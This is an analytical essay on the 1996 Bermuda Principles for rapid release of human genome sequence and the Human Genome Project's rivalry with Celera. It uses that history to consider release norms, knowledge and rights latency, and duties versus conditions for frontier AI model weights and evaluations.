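# Open Release Norms in a Public–Private Technology Race: The Bermuda Principles and Frontier AI

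## Background: the genome race and today's AI developers

The Human Genome Project (HGP) was an international effort, funded by governments and charities, that sequenced the human genome between 1990 and 2003. In February 1996, when most of the genome had not yet been sequenced, its leaders agreed to the Bermuda Principles, which called for laboratories to put new human DNA sequence online rapidly, preferably every day, instead of waiting for a journal to publish it. In May 1998 a company soon to be named Celera Genomics set out to sequence the same genome and sell access to the data. From then on, the HGP was competing with a rival that had no obligation to follow the principles.

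AI companies are in a race today, and they too differ over what to release. Some publish their most capable models for anyone to download, while others keep theirs on private servers. The genome case could serve as a precedent for an agreement among them, though how well it fits depends on details of both fields.

### What sequencing produces

A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA. Biologists write DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for its four chemical bases. The human genome is a little over 3 billion letters long, and sequencing it means finding the order of those letters. The result is a text that anyone with a computer can copy and search. Francis Collins, who led the genome institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told Congress that books containing all the letters would make a stack as high as the Washington Monument (Collins 1998, *Testimony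 on "The Human Genome Project"*).

No machine of the 1990s could read such a text from end to end. Venter (2000), in *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D*, describes how Celera, which J. Craig Venter ran, got around this, and in outline the HGP did the same:

1. Technicians break the DNA into fragments and insert them into bacteria, which copy the fragments as they multiply.
2. A sequencing machine reads each fragment. Dyes mark the four letters, and a laser makes the dyes glow as the DNA leaves a thin tube.
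3. A computer looks for fragments that overlap and joins them in the right order.
4. Researchers search the assembled text for genes and try to work out what each one does.

The third step produces contigs. If one fragment ends with the same long run of letters that another begins with, the two probably came from neighbouring stretches of the genome, and the computer can merge them. The result is a continuous stretch called a contig, from "contiguous" (NHGRI, *Contig*). Collins led NHGRI, the National Human Genome Research Institute. An unfinished genome is a set of contigs with gaps between them, and the contigs grow and merge as more fragments come in.

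People could therefore disagree about how finished a genome was at a given moment. In April 2000 Venter told Congress that the HGP's public data consisted of over 500,000 unordered fragments, averaging 8,000 letters each. Less than three months later, in the *White House Press Briefing* (2000), Collins described uninterrupted stretches of about 200,000 letters. Some of the difference was progress, but the two men were probably measuring different things, and each had a reason to choose his measure.

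The timing of release mattered because contigs are useful long before the whole genome sequence is complete. A geneticist looking for one disease gene needs only the contigs that cover one region of one chromosome. Collins had spent the 1980s on such a search, for the cystic fibrosis gene, and it took about ten years and perhaps 100 investigators. He told the White House press corps that with the database of June 2000, a single postdoctoral researcher could probably do it in a couple of weeks. A laboratory that withheld its contigs for six months could therefore delay other researchers by the same amount of time.

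### Patents and prior art

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention that generally lasts 20 years from the application date. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the invention must be new, useful and not obvious to a person skilled in the field, and the applicant must disclose how it works. Patent offices judge novelty against the prior art, meaning whatever is already known. According to the European Patent Office's *What is prior art?*, an invention counts as prior art if someone, somewhere has already described it. Inventors who publish before applying can therefore lose their chance at a patent, although some countries allow a grace period of six to twelve months.

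Publication can thus block patents, because once a DNA sequence is on a public website, nobody can claim that bare sequence as a new discovery. But people can still patent much of what they do with it. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), the most detailed history of the principles, concludes that daily release effectively prevented patents on genes of unknown function but posed little threat to US patents on genes whose function and commercial value researchers already understood.

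The United States granted patents on genes at the time. The first genetic patents date from 1982, according to NHGRI. A patent holder could decide who used the gene in both research and commercial tests. More than 4,300 human genes had been patented before 2013, according to MedlinePlus, a US government health site. That year the Supreme Court ruled that naturally occurring DNA cannot be patented, though DNA altered in a laboratory still can be.

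### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The HGP started as a 15-year, $3 billion programme. Two US agencies, the NIH and the Department of Energy, ran the American part, and laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and later China joined in. But Maxson Jones and colleagues attribute 90% of the funding for the human sequence to the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. If those two funders agreed, they could largely set the terms for everyone else.

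Venter, a former NIH scientist, and Perkin-Elmer, a manufacturer of sequencing machines, created Celera. In May 1998 they announced that they would "substantially complete" the human sequence in three years, at a tenth of the cost of the federal programme. The HGP first cut the genome into pieces of roughly 150,000 letters, worked out where each piece belonged, and only then broke the pieces into fragments short enough to read. Celera skipped the mapping, fragmented the whole genome at once and relied on a very large computer to reassemble it. This saved a lot of time, but Collins warned that it would also leave tens of thousands of gaps, since fragments are much easier to reassemble when one knows which part of the genome they came from.

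In June 1998, Venter promised Congress that Celera would release data into the public domain at least every three months, and the complete sequence at the end. According to his prepared testimony in the House Committee on Science's *The Human Genome Project* (1998), Celera would earn its money from a fee for online access, from selling the database to drug and biotechnology companies, and from patents on 100 to 300 genes that it had studied closely. This plan was more generous than the simple secrecy people often describe. For example, yourgenome's educational page *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* says the information would go only to paying customers.

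Nothing bound Celera to that schedule, and Collins reported worries that business pressure might erode it. By April 2000 Venter was describing a different arrangement, in which subscribers already had the human data and everyone else would get the sequence free once it was complete. Celera then had five large drug companies as subscribers and compared itself to information services such as Bloomberg. It had also filed 6,500 provisional patent applications. These lapse after a year unless a full application follows, and Venter said the company still planned to pursue patents on only 100 to 300 genes.

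Most of the dates below come from NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Timeline*. The day of Celera's announcement is from the House Committee on Science hearing, and the dates of the two journal issues are from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Major Events in the U.S. Human Genome Project and Related Projects*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 1990 | The HGP officially begins. |
| February 1996 | HGP leaders meet in Bermuda and agree on rapid release. |
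| 9 May 1998 | Venter and Perkin-Elmer announce the company that becomes Celera. |
| 26 June 2000 | Both sides announce their drafts together at the White House. |
| 15–16 February 2001 | The HGP's draft paper appears in *Nature* and Celera's in *Science*. |
| 14 April 2003 | The HGP announces completion, more than two years early. |

The Bermuda meeting came 27 months before Celera's announcement, so the HGP's leaders had their rule in place before they had this rival. The joint announcement of June 2000 was improvised late. In late April, Collins telephoned Ari Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's part of the project, and Patrinos invited him and Venter to his house. Over beer and pizza at four meetings there, they agreed to hold a shared event and to try to publish at the same time, according to the account the three men gave at the White House. Michael Morgan, who managed the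 public consortium for the Wellcome Trust alongside Collins and Patrinos, records in *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* (2011) that Celera eventually put its sequence in GenBank, the public DNA database.

### Model weights and evaluations

In AI, the equivalent of the genome sequence is a file of numbers called weights. A modern AI model has billions or trillions of them. During training, an algorithm feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts that material well. The weights encode much of what the model has learned, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

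Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers. Customers can send questions to the model but never possess it, and the developer can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. Developers of open-weight models post the weights for anyone to download. They need not post the training data or the code used to produce the weights, so outsiders may still know little about how the model was made. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users of open-weight models can often remove the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with hacking or biological weapons, and that the developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

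A released DNA sequence is as easy to copy as model weights and as hard to withdraw. But a sequence is a description, and someone still has to do the biology before it yields a drug or anything else, whereas a model performs tasks as soon as someone runs its weights.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. It consists of the test items, a method for running and scoring them, and the results. Developers routinely publish results when they launch a model. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published scores on 35 benchmarks (standardised sets of test items) that it had selected itself. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in a commentator's newsletter, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Other evaluations measure dangerous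 abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and government institutes run some of these. Since a developer can publish the results and keep the items or the method private, an agreement to "release evaluations" would have to specify which parts it covers.

### Who builds frontier models

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. In late 2026 the best closed models are American, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, which generally trail the best closed models by some months. Price is part of their appeal. Mozilla's technology chief said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that for many routine tasks a cheaper model is good enough and can cost up to 50 times less. Openness also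 has political backing in China. Scientific American reports that President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a Shanghai conference in 2026. The United States has open-weight developers too, but some say they struggle to raise capital because investors doubt that a company can earn enough from a model whose weights are free.

In the genome race, public and charitable money funded the open side, while investors funded the closed side. In AI, there are commercial companies on both sides, and no two funders pay for 90% of the work. These differences affect whether rivals can commit in advance to releasing their results. Whether they should is a separate question, and it is harder for model weights than it was for DNA sequence, because developers cannot take back a model that turns out to be dangerous from people who have already downloaded it.

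## What the Bermuda Principles required, and what a release norm is

The Bermuda Principles are short and exist in more than one version. In the final session of the 1996 meeting, John Sulston, who directed the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, wrote a draft on a whiteboard. Robert Waterston, who ran the sequencing centre at Washington University in St. Louis, led the discussion and edited the wording, and the delegates approved it by a show of hands. The Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an association of genome scientists, later published a revised text, which appears in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*.

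The two versions differ on daily release, the point that people remember best. Sulston's draft, which Maxson Jones and colleagues reproduce, called for automatic release of assemblies "(preferably daily)". HUGO's text said that centres should release assemblies "as soon as possible", and it mentioned daily release only as something that would happen "in some centres".

### The text, clause by clause

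The clause on assemblies covers unfinished sequence, meaning contigs that nobody has yet corrected, longer than 1 kilobase (kb), or 1,000 letters. Sulston and Waterston had used this threshold when sequencing a nematode worm because they thought shorter contigs were unlikely to be accurate. Laboratories were to post these assemblies on their own websites, since the public databases did not yet accept unfinished sequence. Sulston considered this a prerelease that other researchers could use or ignore.

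A sequence is finished once people have corrected its errors, closed its gaps and added annotations marking known genes and other features. Centres were to submit finished sequence "immediately" to the public databases (GenBank in the United States and its European and Japanese counterparts), which copied one another's entries every day. "Immediately" probably allowed some delay, since Sulston and Waterston themselves had promised in a grant proposal of late 1995 to submit finished sequence within two weeks.

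All of this sequence was to be freely available and in the public domain, for both research and commercial development. HUGO's text does not mention patents, but Mark Guyer, a senior official at the NIH genome centre, wrote in a 1996 memo that the principles meant the producers would not try to patent the sequence they generated.

The rule covered human sequence from large-scale centres "funded for the public good". Its stated purpose was to stop those centres from gaining a privileged position in exploiting and controlling the sequence. It did not cover companies, small laboratories or, at first, the other species that the HGP was sequencing. The delegates included officials from the main American, British, German and Japanese funders, but they voted in a personal capacity. They noted that legal constraints might make compliance difficult for some centres and urged funding agencies to promote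 the policy. The principles did not legally bind anyone until a funder wrote them into its grants.

Under a further clause, large centres were to tell HUGO which regions of the genome they intended to sequence, and HUGO would list those regions online. Other laboratories could then see planned sequencing as well as released data.

### The 1997 revision

Delegates at a second Bermuda meeting, in February and March 1997, raised the threshold for releasing assemblies from 1 kb to 2 kb and defined "finished" sequence. Most sequence had to be at least 99.99% accurate, with no more than one error in 10,000 letters, a standard the 1996 delegates had already been leaning towards. A 3-billion-letter genome that just met it would still contain 300,000 errors. The long-term goal was to have no gaps, but the delegates tolerated one per 250,000 letters for the time being and made the centre that had sequenced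 a region responsible for closing its gaps.

The accuracy standard determined how a centre labelled a sequence and where it sent it, but did not delay release, because sequences that fell short still had to be released as unfinished. The delegates wanted separate databases for finished and unfinished sequences, and GenBank soon opened a special division for unfinished data. Centres only had to archive the raw readings from the machines in retrievable form, although the delegates also endorsed a trial in which centres would swap raw data to check one another's work.

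The 1997 report also tightened the rules on plans. A centre could reserve a region for at most a year, the region had to be at least a million letters long, and the centre's total claims could not exceed about three times what it had released in the previous year. The third meeting, in 1998, extended the principles to the mouse, and the HGP's other model organisms followed later that year. *Bermuda 2.0*, a commentary written two decades after the first meeting, describes the principles as a text that each later meeting affirmed, extended and refined.

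### The 24-hour summary

Most short accounts give a simpler and stricter rule. *Bermuda's Legacy* (Contreras, 2010) states that the principles required all DNA sequence data to be in public databases within 24 hours of generation. WashU's *Science article has implications for all rapidly developing fields* (2010), a university news story about the same legal scholar's work, gives the same figure. In June 1998, while defending the HGP against Celera before Congress, Collins also described standards that required release within 24 hours.

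The agreed text is looser. It applied only to assemblies above a certain length, so it left out raw data. Unfinished assemblies went to laboratory websites at first, and the text set no deadline in hours. In a memo after the meeting, Guyer suggested that release might be daily, "but maybe weekly would do". As a condition of its sequencing grants, the NIH asked in April 1996 for release "as rapidly as possible". Even the people who proposed daily release did not always manage it. A month before the meeting, St. Louis was posting its data nightly, but the Sanger Centre was posting weekly.

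Maxson Jones and colleagues call the daily standard partly aspirational, which seems right. "Within 24 hours" fairly describes what the HGP's leaders wanted and what they later told outsiders their policy was, but it overstates what the delegates agreed to in 1996. More careful restatements keep the qualification. For example, the supplement to *Genomic data sharing* (2025), an article in *Nature Reviews Genetics*, includes the words "in some centres".

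### The parts of a release norm

A release norm is a shared rule, agreed before the results exist, about what the parties will release, when, to whom and on what terms. Seven parts are enough to describe the Bermuda Principles and can also describe other schemes.

| Part | In the Bermuda Principles |
|---|---|
| Unit released | Assemblies over 1 kb (2 kb from 1997); finished annotated sequence |
| Event that starts the clock | The computer produces a long enough assembly; the centre finishes a stretch |
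| Delay | As soon as possible, preferably daily; immediately once finished |
| Place | The centre's website; the public databases |
| Terms of use | Public domain |
| Parties | Large-scale centres with public or charitable funding |
| Exceptions | Centres facing legal constraints |

A weakness in one part of a release norm can make the other parts ineffective. If the principles had covered only finished sequence, a centre could have kept its data for as long as it liked by not declaring the work finished, however short the official delay. The rule on assemblies removed most of that discretion, because the release period began when a computer produced an assembly. The unit of release can also cause problems. Celera assembled the whole genome at once, so it had no natural series of completed regions to release, and Maxson Jones and colleagues doubt that "quarterly release" had a clear technical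 meaning for its data.

Several familiar arrangements have only some of these parts. Journal publication is the oldest. *Prepublication Data Release, Latency, and Genome Commons* (Contreras, 2010) describes the traditional practice, in which scientists released data when their analysis appeared in print or shortly afterwards, sometimes years after collection. By 1992 at least 36 journals required authors to deposit their sequences in a database. But authors still decided when to submit a paper, and therefore when the requirement took effect.

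An open-source licence mostly sets out what people may do with something once they have it. It does not oblige anyone to release anything by a given date. The International HapMap Project, which catalogued common human genetic variation, used a licence of this general kind in 2003. KEI (2025), a nonprofit that works on intellectual property, reprints the terms. Users could copy the data for any purpose, including commercial ones, but could not file patents that restricted other people's use of it. They could share the data only with people who had accepted the same licence. The project later dropped its registration requirement.

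A company's own release policy can have nearly all the parts of a norm and still not be one, because nobody else is party to it and the company can change it. Laws also differ from release norms. In *Leviathan in the Commons*, Contreras distinguishes exogenous rules, such as patent and privacy law, from endogenous rules, which govern one resource and come from the community around it. The Bermuda Principles are endogenous, although government agencies helped to write them and later attached them to grants.

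### Duties and conditions

A duty to release requires a party to make a result public by a set time, while a condition on release allows a party to make a result public only once it has met a stated test. The Bermuda Principles impose a duty. Their length threshold is part of that duty rather than a condition, because it sets which assemblies a centre must release, and nothing in the text forbids a centre from posting shorter ones.

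Sulston and Waterston had themselves moved from one kind of rule to the other. Through 1993 they in effect applied a quality condition, withholding unfinished sequence because they did not want colleagues to build on unreliable data. Better assembly and error-scoring software then gave them enough confidence to post preliminary data with a warning. Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington who boycotted the 1996 meeting, thought this went too far. He supported open access and had no wish to patent sequences, but he wanted more than 24 hours to check whether a machine had been running properly before the duty to release applied.

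A laboratory that releases nothing breaks a duty to release but meets a condition on release. Outsiders can notice a broken duty if they know what the laboratory is working on, and one use of a public list of regions planned for sequencing is to tell them. They may discover a broken condition only after the release, when it is too late to take the material back. A condition also needs someone to write the test, run it and decide who has passed.

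For AI, a rule that lets developers post weights only after a model passes a test for dangerous abilities would be a condition, while a rule that requires them to publish evaluation results within a month of launching a model would be a duty. The Bermuda Principles are direct evidence about duties, so applying their lessons to conditions needs a separate argument.

### Knowledge latency and rights latency

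*Data Sharing, Latency Variables and Science Commons* (2010), by University of Utah law professor Jorge Contreras, builds a method around the difference between being able to see data and being free to use it. Knowledge latency is the time between producing a result and others being able to see it. Rights latency is the time until others are free to use it without restriction. If a laboratory produces a sequence in January, posts it in February and lifts all restrictions in July, the knowledge latency is one month and the rights latency is six. Rights latency cannot be shorter than knowledge latency, because nobody can use data they have not seen.

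Contreras proposes that policy designers identify the groups with a stake in the data, work out what each group wants, and then adjust the two latencies until the groups can accept the result. In genomics, the conflict is usually between users who want data early and producers who fear that someone else will publish the main findings first. A designer can offer users a short knowledge latency and producers a longer rights latency. Genome scientists did roughly this after a 2003 meeting in Fort Lauderdale. According to *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data*, they released data immediately, but the standards that followed the meeting let producers keep the "rights" to first publication.

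One dataset can have several rights latencies. Under a policy that NHGRI adopted in 2000, anyone could immediately publish work on particular genes in the HGP's data, but the producers reserved the right to publish the first broad analysis of the whole dataset. A patent can also restrict the use of a sequence for years after the sequence becomes public.

### Seven schemes compared

The table below compares the Bermuda Principles with six other arrangements on the two latencies. It gives the longest delay each scheme allowed, except for Bermuda, where it gives the target. The rights column excludes patents. A scheme counts as a release norm if it bound more than one producer to the same rule before the results existed.

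| Scheme | Knowledge latency | Rights latency | Release norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies' rule, 1992 | 6 months | 6 months | Yes |
| Merck Gene Index, announced 1994 | 48 hours | 48 hours | No, a contract with one laboratory |
| Bermuda Principles, 1996 | About a day | About a day | Yes |
| German scheme, until 1998 | 9 months (6 for member companies) | 9 months | Yes, within Germany |
| Japanese agency's rule, 1998 | 6 months | 6 months | Yes, for finished sequence only |
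| Celera's promise, 1998 | 3 months | 3 months | No, one company's policy |
| Celera's disclosure, 2001 | Nearly 8 months after it announced its draft | Until the HGP sequenced the same gene, by 2003 | No, terms set afterwards |

The NIH and the Department of Energy set the 1992 rule, and laboratories accepted it by taking their funding. The rule allowed six months, a large change at the time from the 12 to 18 months that WashU says were allowed before. The agencies defended the six months as time for researchers to check their data and gain some scientific advantage from it.

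In the Merck project, a drug company paid Waterston's laboratory to sequence short fragments of active genes. *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons* (Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones, 2017) reports that the fragments usually became public within 48 hours and that Merck had to show it had no privileged access. By August 1995, Waterston had released about 163,000 sequences. The project imposed a demanding duty to release data, but it did not bind any other laboratory.

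The German and Japanese cases are borderline because a single national funder set the rule in each. They count here because several laboratories worked under the same terms. German laboratories could ask for up to six months of confidentiality, after which a consortium of eight companies had three months of privileged access. The knowledge latency was therefore shorter for those companies than for everyone else. In Japan, laboratories had up to three months to report finished sequence to the science agency's database, and the agency then took about three more to check it, making the check a condition of release. The agency had no firm rule for unfinished sequence. Both arrangements conflicted with the Bermuda Principles and led to disputes, but their delays don't disqualify them as release norms.

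Celera set the terms of its 2001 disclosure after it had the results, while negotiating over its paper in *Science*. Academic and nonprofit researchers got free access through the company's website, and they could patent discoveries they made with the data without owing Celera anything. Noncommercial users could get the data free in batches of up to a million letters, and other users needed a subscription or an access agreement. These terms no longer mattered for a gene once the HGP had sequenced it, because anyone could then get the same information from GenBank.

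In 1998 Celera promised quarterly release, a faster schedule than the US rule of 1992 or the German and Japanese schemes, but it never kept the promise.

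## Whether the race produced the principles

The Bermuda vote came before Celera existed, and Sulston and Waterston had moved to daily release in late 1994, more than a year before the vote. The HGP therefore did not adopt daily release to stop Celera from patenting the human genome, though that story is familiar. Venter complained about it when Maxson Jones and colleagues interviewed him in 2012, saying that people still wrote that the public laboratories had to dump their data every night because of "the evil guy".

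Commercial rivalry could still have shaped the rule, even though Celera did not. Before Celera, other companies had been trading in human gene data and applying for patents since the early 1990s. Venter ran the laboratory that supplied one of them.

### The worm laboratories

Daily release grew out of research on the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The biologist Sydney Brenner began studying it in Cambridge in the 1960s, and visitors to his laboratory, including Waterston, later set up other worm laboratories. These researchers divided the work by parts of the worm's body. Because the projects took years and papers were slow to appear, they kept one another informed through meetings and a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. By the late 1980s there were about 100 such laboratories.

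Sulston had a practical reason to share unfinished work. In 1983 he started a physical map of the worm's genome, which meant working out how thousands of overlapping DNA fragments lined up along the chromosomes. One or two central laboratories could best find the overlaps, but the wider community of worm researchers could more easily match fragments to known genes, since different laboratories studied different genes. Sulston therefore had to give them the incomplete map so that they could help finish it. Computer networks were so slow that he often sent magnetic tapes, and a month or more could pass between updates.

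The same habits carried over into sequencing. In February 1994 Sulston and Waterston offered preliminary sequence to other worm biologists on request, and by the end of the year they were posting it for anyone to download. Waterston attributes the change to better software, a good experience with the earlier sharing, and perhaps the two laboratories' growing work on human DNA. His files contain no notes on some crucial decisions, so Maxson Jones and colleagues had to reconstruct them from grant applications and other documents. Sulston gave a different reason in one surviving remark. After a workshop on human chromosome 22 in late 1994, when he was worried about mistrust among scientists, he told Waterston that an absolute rule of immediate release was a key step in gaining the community's trust. In his memoir, *The Common Thread* (2002), he recalls rivalries over that chromosome, which makes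 up only about 1% of the genome.

Patents hardly mattered in worm research because nobody expected to sell worm genes. The Wellcome Trust had declined to pay for the worm sequence because it had no obvious medical use. Rapid sharing therefore arose where there was little commercial threat, which is the best evidence that such a threat was not necessary for it. The evidence is weaker for *daily* sharing, since both laboratories were also sequencing human DNA by late 1994. Their motives were also not purely practical. Sulston had held socialist views since the 1960s, and Jane Rogers, a colleague at the Sanger Centre, linked his attachment to rapid sharing to "the hippie culture of freedom".

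Other genome projects coordinated their work with longer delays before releasing data. Olson usually showed his yeast maps to collaborators before publication but never released data daily. Projects mapping the mouse and human genomes had recently cut their delay from 90 days to 30, and a project on the plant *Arabidopsis* had chosen three months. The need to coordinate therefore explains why a large project would want data before publication, but not why the HGP chose a day over a month.

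### Patents on gene fragments

In June 1991 Venter, Mark Adams and their colleagues, then at the NIH, announced that they had sequenced fragments of about 600 genes active in the human brain. A cell that is using a gene makes RNA copies of it. The researchers converted these copies into DNA and read a short stretch, called an expressed sequence tag (EST). An EST is long enough to identify a gene but usually shows little about what the gene does. The NIH's technology-transfer office nevertheless applied for patents on the fragments and on the full-length gene copies they came from.

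James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, ran the NIH genome centre at the time and hated the patent applications. The NIH director, Bernadine Healy, supported them, and Watson resigned. The US patent office rejected the first applications in 1992, and Healy's successor abandoned the effort in 1994. In the meantime, Britain's Medical Research Council, which funded its own gene-mapping programme, decided to file defensive patents for as long as the American applications were pending. The programme also temporarily suspended access to its gene-fragment data. The two public agencies had no shared rule on data release, and each had given the other a reason to withhold data.

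Private companies entered the field over the same years. Venter and Adams left the NIH to run The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR), a nonprofit laboratory tied to a company called Human Genome Sciences. Academics could look at TIGR's fragments, but Sulston writes that Human Genome Sciences' licensee, the drug maker SmithKline Beecham, first had exclusive access for six months to a year. Another company, Incyte, charged for its database and kept rights over what users developed from it. Celera's later plan to sell subscriptions was a variation on this existing business.

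The drug company Merck disliked this trend as much as the academics did. Its vice-president for research, Alan Williamson, worried that a firm working on many genes at once would need permission from many patent holders. Merck responded by contracting with Waterston's laboratory. From January 1995 it paid for 4,000 ESTs a week over two years, all to be released in public databases. The American grace period gave companies a year after publication to file for patents, and Sulston thought they would struggle to work out what so many genes did in that time. So a year before the Bermuda meeting, Waterston, one of the two men who would propose the principles, was already running a rapid-release project whose sponsor wanted to limit other people's patents.

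The fight over BRCA2, a gene that raises the risk of breast cancer, affected Sulston more directly. Mike Stratton of Britain's Institute of Cancer Research had been searching for the gene with Mark Skolnick, who had founded Myriad Genetics. Stratton ended the collaboration after learning that Myriad would patent the gene and keep exclusive rights to tests and treatments. The Sanger Centre then sequenced the region for Stratton and put the result online on 23 November 1995, knowing that this might also help Skolnick. Within two weeks Stratton's team had confirmed one mutation and found five more. Myriad filed for a patent the day before the team's paper appeared.

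Sulston concluded that sequencers needed a common commitment to openness, but Myriad still got its patents even though Stratton's laboratory had released the sequence openly through the Sanger Centre. Olson later told Maxson Jones and colleagues that if the HGP's aim had been to pre-empt gene patents, it chose the worst possible technical strategy, because it did not target genes. By Sulston's figure, the RNAs used to find genes correspond to only about 1.5% of human DNA. A project like Merck's would have put far more genes into the public domain for the same money. The patent dispute gave people a strong reason to want human sequence in the public domain, but it poorly explains the HGP's sequencing plan and only partly explains daily release.

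### Why the large centres needed an agreement

In 1994 Sulston and Waterston proposed that their laboratories each sequence about a third of the genome and leave the rest to everyone else. Their more cautious funders gave the Sanger Centre enough for a sixth of the genome, and gave Waterston a quarter of what he had asked for in the first year. Sulston describes two ways to get a whole genome: do it yourself faster than everyone else, or get everybody together. Waterston leaned towards the first, but the budgets probably ruled it out. No laboratory could finish alone, so the large centres needed partners who trusted them.

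That trust was hard to establish because a centre that sequences a region sees its genes first, and in a fast-moving field even a few weeks' lead could be enough to find a disease gene. Elbert Branscomb, who later ran the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, compared the problem to keeping gold diggers from pocketing the gold. A short deadline is clearly better than a monthly one here because it leaves the centre almost no time to look through the data before everyone else can.

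The money added to the pressure, because a few groups were receiving very large public and charitable grants to produce something that thousands of biologists wanted. Morgan says that the principles helped to dispel the impression that a small, privileged cabal had an unprecedented advantage over other scientists. Eric Lander, who ran the genome centre at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, used the word "realpolitik" for the argument that the groups with the most public funding had to serve the rest of their field.

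Morgan, Sulston and Waterston came up with the idea of an international meeting to settle who would sequence what and how they would manage the data. Wellcome Collection's *International Strategy Meetings*, an archive's description of the surviving papers, also describes the first meeting's aim as agreement on sequencing regions. People remember the meeting for data release, which was one of several items on the agenda.

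### The 1996 debate

About 50 people met at the Hamilton Princess Hotel in Bermuda from 25 to 28 February 1996. Sulston and Waterston made their proposal in an interlude between the second and third sessions. Collins's handwritten notes from that interlude record both the immediate release of contigs over 1,000 letters and "No patenting of genomic sequence", so patents were part of their case for release from the start.

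The transcript shows a good deal of unease about releasing data so quickly. One delegate asked what harm it would do to wait another week and finish a piece of sequence properly, since there was already enough sloppy data. Another said that many people disliked "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see what had gone wrong in the laboratory over the previous two weeks. This delegate wanted a precedent of regular release but thought it too early to insist on nightly release. A third told Sulston and Waterston, "The two of you are powerful enough that I'm basically won over", but admitted to being a little uncomfortable. The pair's supporters replied that both academic and commercial groups had made good use of unfinished data in the case of BRCA2.

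Patents caused less disagreement than one might expect. The delegates broadly opposed patents on sequence of unknown function, and several looked forward to patents on later inventions. One argued that the "naked sequence" should be public because this would encourage patentable work by others. The delegates spent more time discussing whether the HGP's leaders or HUGO should issue a statement about patents, which HUGO did in 1997.

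At the end of the meeting, Sulston asked for a show of hands. The project's newsletter and Guyer both reported unanimous endorsement, but later recollections vary. Sulston was "amazed" that everyone put a hand up. Morgan remembered dissenting voices. Olson, who had stayed away from the meeting, doubted that even a majority supported the principles. Maxson Jones and colleagues point out that Collins wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one place and "I think we agreed" in another. This is weaker evidence of dissent than it looks, because the more doubtful note dates from the interlude and the firmer one from the final session, and agreement may have grown in between.

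All or nearly all of the delegates probably did raise their hands, but they voted in the open, seated in a horseshoe, with officials from the two dominant funders in the room. Lander had discussed the idea with Sulston and Waterston beforehand, while Jane Peterson, who oversaw sequencing grants at the NIH, had no warning. Masahira Hattori of the University of Tokyo got the impression that most of the British and American delegates already knew the outline. The show of hands is therefore decent evidence that nobody wanted to object in public, but much weaker evidence that everyone was convinced.

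### The case against daily release

After the meeting, Olson wrote to Waterston with his objections. He did not think any scientist should be forced to release raw data in what amounted to real time. He also disliked the procedure, which he saw as railroading people through an "unwise conversion of a technical issue into a moral one". Years later he contrasted an ideal world where data flowed smoothly with his own laboratory, where technicians fell ill and computers broke down.

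Venter and Adams argued in *Science* that researchers should be cautious about releasing or using data that nobody, including the laboratory that produced it, had carefully reviewed. They did not object to centres choosing nightly release, but they opposed imposing it on every laboratory in genome research, because a practice that suited a few very large centres might be quite wrong for the others.

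TIGR's commercial ties may not explain this, because Venter's record is mixed. He had fought with Human Genome Sciences because the company wanted to keep data private for at least a year, while he wanted to release it on publication. In 1997 he ended the arrangement, giving up $38 million in payments by his own account, and TIGR deposited a very large amount of sequence the next day. He seems to have held the fairly conventional view that data should come out with the paper, and to have disliked both earlier and later release.

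Sulston replied that critics had misunderstood his proposal. The daily data was only a "prerelease", he said, and did not affect the quality of the finished sequence. The Sanger Centre warned users on its website that the data was incomplete, might contain errors or be misidentified, and should be used at their own risk. According to Sulston and his colleague David Bentley, the prerelease also reduced duplicated work and protected large centres from suspicion that they were exploiting the sequence unfairly.

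The warning label largely answers the worry about unchecked data, provided that users read it. Experience with the worm genome suggested that users could cope with such data. But a label does not help a small laboratory that lacks the staff or software to post data every night, so the second complaint, that one rule applied to very unequal laboratories, went mostly unanswered. In practice, the HGP dealt with this problem by tolerating slower release at many centres.

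### What Celera changed

In 1996 some delegates saw daily release as a political risk. During the final session, one of them mentioned a candidate for high office in the United States who would read the statement and conclude that the publicly funded genome project should stop. The objection would be that taxpayers were paying for expensive data that the project gave away to everyone, including foreign competitors.

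Two years later, the HGP's leaders were using daily release to keep the project going. Venter's announcement in May 1998 meant Congress might see no point in paying for a second human genome. Venter suggested that the public project could sequence the mouse instead. Sulston recalls that colleagues arrived at a conference that week in "shock, anger and despair", and he thought the new company's philosophy directly contradicted the Bermuda agreements.

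On 17 June 1998, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Science asked whether Celera's private plan was realistic, and whether it would make the federal programme redundant or complement it. Collins used daily release as part of his case for continued government funding. He called Celera's promise of quarterly release commendable but weaker than the international standard, and said that any delay could waste other researchers' effort. Celera might also abandon that schedule, and if the public project had stopped by then, nobody would be left to supply the sequence.

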